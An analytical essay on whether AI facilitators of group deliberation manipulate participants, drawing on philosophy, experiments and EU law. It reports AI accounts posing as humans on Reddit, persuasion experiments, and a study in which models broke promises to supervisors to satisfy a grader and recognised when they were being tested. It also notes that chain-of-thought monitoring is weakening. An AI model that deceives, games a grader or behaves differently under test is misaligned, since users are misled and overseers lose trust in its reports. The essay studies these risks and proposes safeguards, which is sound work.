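In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer is trying to move someone further from certain ideals: beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. The same emotional appeal can be manipulative or not, depending on which way it is meant to move the person, so a vivid description of starving children can be honest moral persuasion.

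This account covers manipulation that creates no false belief. In one example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he wants, so the sulking tells her nothing new, but it makes her give his preference more weight than she should. A facilitator could similarly make a group give one member's proposal too much weight by mentioning it in every summary.

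Noggle judges manipulation by the influencer's own ideals. He chose this standard so that manipulation would work like lying. A person who asserts what they believe is false is lying, even if it turns out to be true. By the same standard, a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority is not manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this and adds that sincere racism may be worse than manipulation. Developers who honestly believed that every group is better off agreeing would not count as manipulators either, however hard their facilitator pushed for agreement.

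Open pressure is also difficult for this account. Nagging and peer pressure seem manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they need not create any faulty belief or emotion. Noggle revised the theory in 2025 to cover them by counting giving in against one's better judgment as another kind of mistake.

### Influence without regard for reasons

Klenk argues that what manipulators have in common is carelessness, not secrecy. They try to get a person to do, think or feel something, and they disregard whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. To apply this to software, one can ask whether the designers would have chosen the same feature if it had revealed no reasons to users. If a meditation app sends reminders because they show people why a break would help, the reminders are not manipulative. If the company would have sent them anyway to keep people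 using the app, they are. (Klenk's own version of this example has the "yes" and "no" the wrong way round, but the definition is clear.)

This definition is broad. Most sellers don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons to buy, and parents often influence small children by whatever works. Klenk accepts that these cases count as manipulation because manipulation in this sense is not always wrong. But then calling a facilitator manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should object to it.

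### The five acts compared

The table shows whether each act would count as manipulation under the four accounts.

| Act | Hidden influence | Bypassing or subverting reason | Leading astray | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demoting a hostile post | Yes, if the purpose is secret | Arguably, since readers cannot weigh a post they never see | No, if the designers think such posts mislead people | Yes, if the designers care only about the effect |
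| Proposing politer wording | Not of the writer; perhaps of a partner who doesn't know | No | No, unless the politeness is insincere | No, if the aim is to help people understand each other |
| Repeating one member's number | Only if someone means to hide the effect | Only if someone means to anchor the group | Only if someone means to give the number undue weight | Yes, if the designers want agreement by any means |
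| Arguing a position the system does not hold | Not if the facilitator labels it | No | No, if the aim is to bring out neglected evidence | No |
| Posing as a person with experience | Yes | Yes, except on the literal reading | Yes | Yes |

Views of manipulation come closest to agreement in condemning AI systems that pose as people. The Zurich team's Reddit accounts hid that they were AI, gave people false beliefs, and posted whichever reply a model judged best. Only the literal version of the bypassing view doesn't count this as manipulation, because a reader who changes their mind after hearing from an apparent abuse survivor is reasoning sensibly from a false premise. This seems a better reason to reject the literal version than to excuse the accounts.

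All four accounts would allow a facilitator to argue against an early agreement if it said it was playing devil's advocate. Without that label, members would probably take the objection for the system's real assessment of the evidence. Susser and colleagues could then object to the hidden purpose. Noggle could object too if the facilitator asserted things its designers believed to be false.

When software suggests a politer wording, the writer can see the suggestion and refuse it, so for the writer this is a clear case of facilitation. But the partner may feel more respected than the writer intended. A writer who accepts sympathetic wording without meaning it misleads the partner, so on Noggle's account the manipulator would be the writer, not the software's designers.

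The accounts disagree most about demoting a hostile post. In the largest feed experiment, the researchers told recruits that their feeds would change but not that they hoped to reduce political hostility. Susser and colleagues could object to that secrecy. Under Noggle's account, the researchers did nothing manipulative if they believed that hostile posts give people an exaggerated picture of the other party. Under Klenk's test, it matters whether the researchers would have kept a ranker that reduced polarization without showing anyone anything worth knowing. Perhaps they would have, since they judged the rankers mostly by survey scores. Announcing the purpose would answer the objection about secrecy but would not settle whether the researchers passed Klenk's test.

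These definitions mostly describe one person influencing another, but a group can go wrong in ways no single member would notice. Klenk retells a case in which Japanese propagandists in World War II promised good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. The Black soldiers knew the promise was false, but white soldiers could not be sure that they knew. Distrust spread, and the Americans withdrew the Black units. The propaganda worked by changing what soldiers believed about one another. A facilitator that announces a consensus could have a similar effect if a member with doubts concludes that nobody else shares them and keeps quiet.

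### When nobody meant to change the result

In the charity experiment, groups with an AI facilitator gave less to a women's fund, though nobody appears to have wanted the facilitators to have that effect. For influence to be manipulation, Susser and colleagues require that it be hidden intentionally, Noggle requires an intention to lead astray, and the bypassing view, as Gorin states it, also requires intention. The drift therefore doesn't count as manipulation under any of these accounts.

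Klenk's account comes closer, because the researchers did want the groups to agree. If they had not cared whether the summaries brought out any reasons, they would have manipulated people into agreeing. The manipulation would lie in the agreement, not in the women's fund's lower share, because they had no aim concerning the fund. But they did show some care about reasons, since one of their two facilitators spoke up when a group agreed before anyone had given any. That facilitator still produced the larger drop in the fund's share, so a carefully designed facilitator can shift a result.

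The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several ways to describe such effects: dropping the requirement of intention, saying that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or calling the influence "manipulation-like." "Unintended steering" is plainer, and it leaves open how much blame anyone deserves. But the word "unintended" should not sound reassuring, because the fund loses the same amount either way.

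Suppose a foundation reads the results and uses the same facilitator next year without telling anyone about the drift. It may not want the drift, but it is now deliberately hiding it, which is much closer to what Susser and colleagues describe. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do what one wants, combined with recklessness about the method. The foundation might meet that condition too. Unchanged software could therefore cause drift by accident at first and become a means of manipulation once the organizer knows about the drift and hides it.

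Intention is even harder to find in systems that improve by trial and error. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests notifications and screen designs and keeps whichever increase votes for a candidate. It could settle on methods that we would call manipulative in a human campaigner, although no person chose them. One could still hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care to prevent this. Noggle thought the best protection against manipulation was for people to examine their own motives, since outsiders can seldom know them. If a system has no motives to examine, someone has to measure its effects instead.

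### Four practical tests

Organizers do not have to define manipulation first. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill's suggestion that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the specific feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether it is a problem. Four tests follow from the features discussed so far.

*Would the influence survive disclosure?* An organizer could test this by telling half the groups exactly how a facilitator works and comparing their decisions with those of the other half. A good argument can still persuade people who know why someone is making it, while a fake survivor's story loses its force once people know it is fake. But some troubling influences still work after disclosure. Klenk describes an online marketer who knows why she sees ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches, and who begins to doubt her plans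 anyway. Harmless techniques can also fail the test, since a devil's advocate may have less effect once everyone knows it is only playing a part.

*Does it favor an outcome?* Comparing groups with and without the facilitator can reveal this, as it did for the women's fund. But shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If a facilitator pushed half its groups up 10 points and the other half down 10 points, the average shift would be zero, even though every group ended up 10 points from where it would otherwise have been. Favoring an outcome isn't always a fault. The facilitator in the hiring experiment was meant to make groups more likely to choose the best candidate, and it did.

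*Can members correct it?* Members of the charity groups could, because each of them set a final allocation alone. But people can correct only the mistakes they notice, and they can't restore a demoted post they never saw. They also need some confidence to say, in front of a group, that a fluent system has misreported them, so the right to correct a summary may be least useful to the quiet members whom facilitation should help.

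*Would it work as well for a false or unfair conclusion?* Researchers could instruct a facilitator to promote the second-best candidate in the hiring task. If it succeeded about as often as the ordinary facilitator led groups to the best one, then its success did not depend on the evidence. Anchoring would probably fail this test, because repeating a number can pull a group toward it whether or not the number is fair. But James's arguments against God would pass easily if they were sound. Translation would fail because it helps a liar as much as an honest speaker, but nobody thinks that makes it manipulative. A question such as animals versus orphans also has no agreed false conclusion to test. Researchers could try leading similar groups to opposite conclusions, but success would prove little if both sides had good arguments.

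### What disclosure does

The first test assumes that people can use what they learn. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in an online experiment in which 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a topic such as managing money. The AI had secret instructions to push each person toward a harmful belief. After the AI's third reply, about half the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the screen labeled replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could click to see the manipulative wording and the hidden motive.

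People moved an average of 15.3 points toward the AI's goal on a 100-point scale without the disclosures, and 3.3 points with them. The difference of about 12 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 8 to 16, so the disclosures probably had a substantial effect. Some of the remaining shift may have come from the three replies people read before the warning appeared. Some people may also have been reluctant to report that they had changed their minds because they knew the researchers suspected manipulation.

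During the chat, participants who had been warned showed no resistance in 40 percent of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5 percent. Their trust in its good intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, but their stated intention to follow some of its advice fell by only 0.52.

The labels were accurate because they came from the manipulative AI's own record of which tactic it was about to use, which an outside monitor would not have. Smith and colleagues first tried to detect the tactics from the text alone but gave up. When two of the researchers labeled the same 100 replies, their agreement was only moderate (0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). An LLM classifier hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). If researchers who study manipulation cannot reliably agree on which replies contain it, an auditor who reads only transcripts will probably miss a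 lot.

The experiment also had no honest AI for comparison, so it cannot show whether people would have ignored good advice if a mistaken label had appeared beside it. In a group discussion, such a label might discredit a quiet member's point just because the facilitator had repeated it.

Disclosure can also keep people away. In a German survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if they learned that AI would facilitate it, and they expected it to be of lower quality. These effects were weaker among people who saw AI as beneficial. An organizer who discloses the AI may therefore end up with a group that likes AI more than the public does, which matters especially if the topic is technology. Recruiting more widely or offering a human facilitator might reduce the problem.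 Hiding the AI would increase participation by including people who would have refused if they had known.

### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ban has applied since February 2, 2025, which was while the Zurich experiment was still running. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the ban, but they are not binding. The relevant provision, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of the following are true:

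1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers a city that runs a facilitator as well as the company that built it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behavior of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
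4. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
5. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In the Commission's examples, as summarized by the law firm Freshfields, hidden images that people process without noticing are subliminal, and background sounds that make users anxious can be purposefully manipulative. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban under certain conditions. The word "purposefully" therefore matters, even though the provision also covers distortion that is only an effect and not an objective. A company that deliberately used anxiety-inducing sounds could not escape the ban by saying it never wanted to distort anyone's decisions, but an accidental anchor in a summary probably isn't covered.

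Of the five acts, posing as a person with relevant experience is the most likely to fall under the ban because it is plainly deceptive, but conceding a point in an online debate is not obviously a harmful decision. The Zurich team would also have had other defenses, since Switzerland is outside the EU and the AI Act exempts AI systems made solely for scientific research. An AI account that posed as a recovered patient and persuaded sick people to stop taking their medicine would be a much clearer violation.

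The other four acts are probably legal as the researchers carried them out. Politer wording and devil's advocacy give people something they can examine and reject. The drift away from the women's fund was unintended and involved little money. Demoting posts is less clearly legal, because a related experiment found that hiding toxic posts worsened people's mental health. However, Article 5(1)(a) requires the harm to come from a decision that people were tricked into making, and this harm seems to have come directly from the altered feed.

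None of the four philosophical accounts makes harm a condition of manipulation. The friends who shared articles about calories manipulated someone, according to Susser and colleagues, but they probably did that person some good. A legislature has reason to require harm as well before it bans a product, but that requirement means an AI facilitator could manipulate a group on any of these accounts and still comply with Article 5(1)(a).

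Article 50 of the act covers disclosure, and the legislature set it to apply from August 2, 2026. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. An AI facilitator would need such a notice, and so would an account like the ones in Zurich. A feed ranker probably would not, since nobody converses with it, and the partner who receives a reworded message from another person probably would not get a notice either. Organizations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also say that an AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A city whose staff check an AI summary of a consultation could therefore publish it without a label.

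Article 50 requires that people know they are talking to an AI, but it does not require organizers to disclose the AI's instructions or how it tends to affect a group's decisions.

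## What changes when the AI systems are more capable

Most of the steering that researchers have measured came from fairly modest systems. The charity facilitators ran on small, cheap models from 2025, and the Habermas Machine ran on a model from 2022. Newer models write better arguments, can run thousands of meetings at once and can speak for absent people. They are also harder to supervise in some respects.

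### AI that argues better than experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to win them over, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

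| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, 43 of them practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was not statistically significant.

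The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up.

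In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

These effects might matter less outside the experiments, where few people would spend 14 minutes debating a stranger by text without being paid. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. In the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But a group that votes at the end of a meeting decides before the effect fades.

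An AI might also influence people by appearing to change its mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), one AI tried to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. For most of them, a second AI, Yuu, joined as a fellow skeptic. In some conversations, Yuu became convinced on the third of five turns. Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, those who saw it become convinced changed their eating intentions by 0.63 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it stay unconvinced.

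However, they did not change significantly more than people who never met Yuu. People who met an unconvinced Yuu ended up 0.36 points below that group, a significant difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unconvinced AI discourages people than that a newly convinced AI persuades them.

A facilitator with these abilities should not argue for an option or act as if the group had won it over. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a facilitator that volunteers ten facts for one side and four for the other is arguing for the first side, even if every fact is true and it never states a view. It would be safer for the facilitator to supply facts only when members ask, to cite sources, and to search equally hard for facts on each side.

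Even a facilitator that only asks questions can change people's views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which people's positions became less extreme after an AI asked them to explain the arguments for their own views and added no information. A limit on length would reduce the AI's advantage in volume but would not stop all steering. In the second charity study by Parisi and colleagues, the less talkative of the two facilitators, at about 120 words per discussion, reduced the women's fund's share more.

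### One model in a thousand meetings

Suppose 1,000 neighborhood groups each have $10,000 to divide, and the same model facilitates all of them. If it lowers one cause's share by 5.5 percentage points, as a facilitator did to the women's fund, that cause loses $550 per group and $550,000 in total. If 1,000 different people facilitated instead, each independently shifting the share by about 5.5 points up or down, most of the shifts would cancel out, and the typical error in the total would be about $17,000.

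No group could notice the AI's effect from its own result. Suppose groups' allocations to the cause vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. If someone picked one group with the AI and one without, the group with the AI would give less to the cause about 58 percent of the time, versus 50 percent if the AI had no effect.

Detecting the shift reliably takes a large experiment. The number of groups needed in each arm, with and without the AI, is

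2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5.5² ≈ 207,

or about 210. The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent two-sided significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift of this size. A shift half as large would take four times as many groups. A city with 30 groups, half of them without the AI, would have only about a 12 percent chance of finding the 5.5-point shift.

The number of groups needed depends heavily on how much groups differ. With a standard deviation of 12 points, about 75 groups per arm would be enough, which is roughly the number of discussions of the women's fund under each condition in the charity experiment.

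One advantage of a shared leaning is that someone can measure it once and correct it everywhere. Nobody is likely to measure the separate leanings of 1,000 human facilitators, and those leanings may not cancel out if the facilitators share training or background. Parisi and colleagues did not include human facilitators, mainly because of cost, so it is unknown whether people would have shifted the allocations less. But somebody has to pool the results before anyone can correct the model, and the company that supplies it or a national agency is much better placed to do that than any one town.

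### Agents that speak for people, or pass as them

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that represent absent people. Each agent interviews someone about a question, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. 746 Americans tried this method and two alternatives, each time dividing a budget among four AI policy priorities. In one alternative, they joined the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents playing invented people. In the other, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

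On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction with taking part themselves at 7.6, with having an agent at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. By this measure, agents closed only a little over half of the gap between the single AI and direct participation. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap, based on a separate questionnaire, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. Nobody in the study deliberated with other people, so it cannot show how well agents compare with an ordinary discussion.

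Suppose a city used this method and announced that five parties had agreed on a budget. If it followed the experiment, one agent would represent a real person and the other four would represent people a model had invented, so at most one person would have consented to the agreement. Even if every agent represented a resident, the residents would have consented to being interviewed and represented, but not to whatever compromise their agents later accepted. They also would not have heard why their preferred options lost, which makes it harder to get the consent of those who lost. An agent's agreement should count only as a proposal until the person it represents has read and accepted it.

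Equal numbers of agents do not guarantee equal influence. In 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less won budgets closer to the wishes of the people they represented. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. If people supplied their own agents, someone who could afford a better model might get more of what they wanted. Four-fifths of the human participants were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

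Agents can still be useful. People already send lawyers and union officials to speak for them, and without agents many residents would have no say. One participant in the study found it hard to keep up with the AI speakers in the direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace those people.

Consent is a more serious problem when members don't know that an AI is present. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put people in three-member text chats to rank survival items, write creatively or discuss an ethical dilemma. Some groups contained one or two undisclosed AI agents. Afterward, 786 people judged whether each teammate was human. They labeled 32 percent of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28 percent of the human teammates. Their judgments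 were statistically no better than chance.

Using the same conversations, software could identify the AI agents very accurately. People mostly relied on speed, fluency and whether answers sounded scripted, which were poor clues. A platform could therefore check for agents without relying on members to spot them, and it could also verify identities. Someone hiding an agent would presumably change its style to evade the software, so verifying identities seems more dependable.

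A person who agrees to discuss a question with two neighbors has not agreed to discuss it with one neighbor and an AI. If the two people disagree and the group votes, the AI's vote decides the result. The people may sincerely accept that result, but only because they believe the AI is human. The AI's behavior can also affect how much they trust it. Yan and colleagues found that people trusted supportive agents considerably more than contrarian ones, though they recognized neither as AI.

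### Systems trained to win approval

Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model can learn to satisfy the grader that assigns the scores instead of doing what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards.

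In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Further training apparently made the model more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader.

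A company might similarly train a facilitator on participants' ratings. One version might learn to help groups and another to get good ratings. The two would behave the same as long as people could recognize good help, but would differ when people could not. For example, leaving a quiet member's point out of a summary would not lower the ratings if nobody noticed.

Supervisors sometimes look for such problems in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

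This may matter less for facilitators than for AI systems that work alone on long tasks. A facilitator affects a group only through the messages it sends, so researchers can measure its effects without reading its reasoning. The models that Højmark and colleagues tested also lacked the safety training that companies normally add before release. But if a facilitator behaves differently when it appears to be under test, laboratory results may not hold in real meetings.

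### The case for going ahead

Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI should help large numbers of people deliberate despite these risks. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members. Town halls favor people with free time and confidence, and often exclude shift workers and people who don't speak the language well. AI could translate, simplify, summarize and moderate for tens of thousands of people, and each additional person would cost little.

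They present the choice as between AI designed for good deliberation and AI designed for engagement, since people will argue about politics online either way. They also discuss a third option, online forums with good rules, human moderators and no AI. They accept that such forums can work on a modest scale, but no human team could read and sort tens of thousands of contributions as they arrive.

They still want AI kept "at arm's length from formal democratic decision-making". They prefer systems that find agreement among people's own statements over systems that generate the statements, though their paper lists the Habermas Machine, which generates statements, among tools that identify agreement. They also say the evidence shows that parts of AI-assisted deliberation work in carefully designed settings, but not that they work reliably everywhere.

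The argument is convincing for translation, because many people would not take part without it. It is less convincing for a facilitator in a meeting that would have happened anyway, because the benefit then has to come from a better discussion. The charity experiment found little sign that discussion improved.

Enríquez and colleagues propose making AI help optional, having people validate what it writes, and offering several suggestions so that no single one becomes an anchor. People checking the text will catch a misquoted opinion more easily than a false claim about the world, since participants in the persuasion experiments judged accuracy badly.

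### What each safeguard would catch

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison groups without AI | Drift that nobody intended | Drift in a single meeting, or in too few meetings |
| Several independent models | Errors and leanings peculiar to one model | Leanings that the models share |
| Published instructions | A biased or undeclared aim | Habits that come from the model's training |
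| Outside audit | False reporting, secret instructions and undisclosed agents | Behavior that changes during tests |
| Right to a human facilitator | Little directly, but people who object can refuse the AI | Effects on everyone who stays with the AI |
| Limits on binding use | Little directly, but a bad result does less damage | Changed opinions that people take into a later vote |

Comparison groups are the only safeguard in the table that would have revealed the drift away from the women's fund. Organizers should assign them at random and keep running some after a system is in general use, because otherwise there will soon be nothing to compare it with. The comparison gives people something specific to debate, though it cannot show which result is better.

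Using several models reduces the overall leaning only if the models lean differently. If four models each lean by about 5.5 points in independent directions, and each serves a quarter of the groups, the typical overall leaning falls to about 2.75 points. If all four lean the same way, it stays at about 5.5. Anthis and colleagues cite research finding that leading models reflect a fairly narrow range of human values, so some shared leaning is likely. An easier way to use several models is to have each summarize the same discussion and ask the members about any differences.

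Publishing a system's instructions is easy and would let a group object to an aim such as reaching consensus. But, as the charity drift showed, people can't predict from even clear instructions what a model will do with them. Organizers should still publish the instructions, but not as evidence that the system is neutral.

An outside auditor can compare a system's published instructions with the ones it actually uses and check the organizer's figures. Tests of the model's behavior are less dependable. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, models recognized that they were being tested, and one of them sided with users because it expected the grader to reward that. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how advances in AI could weaken auditing further. An auditor should therefore examine both staged meetings and, with the participants' consent, a random sample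 of real ones.

A right to a human facilitator makes consent more meaningful, because people can refuse the AI without giving up their say. In a shared discussion, this right requires a separate room whose conclusions count equally. Organizers should not use these rooms as comparison groups, because people who ask for a human probably differ from those who don't. The human facilitator may also have leanings.

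Keeping the results advisory limits the harm from every kind of failure, including unforeseen ones. But officials can act on an advisory result, as Warren County did when it cited its consultation in asking for federal money. A separate public vote would be a better safeguard, though people might still vote for what the AI had persuaded them to support.

Waiting before the vote could help with that. Most of the persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded within five to ten months, so people voting later would be less influenced by it, but they might also have forgotten some of what they learned. The researchers took no measurements in between, so it isn't known whether a week would be long enough.
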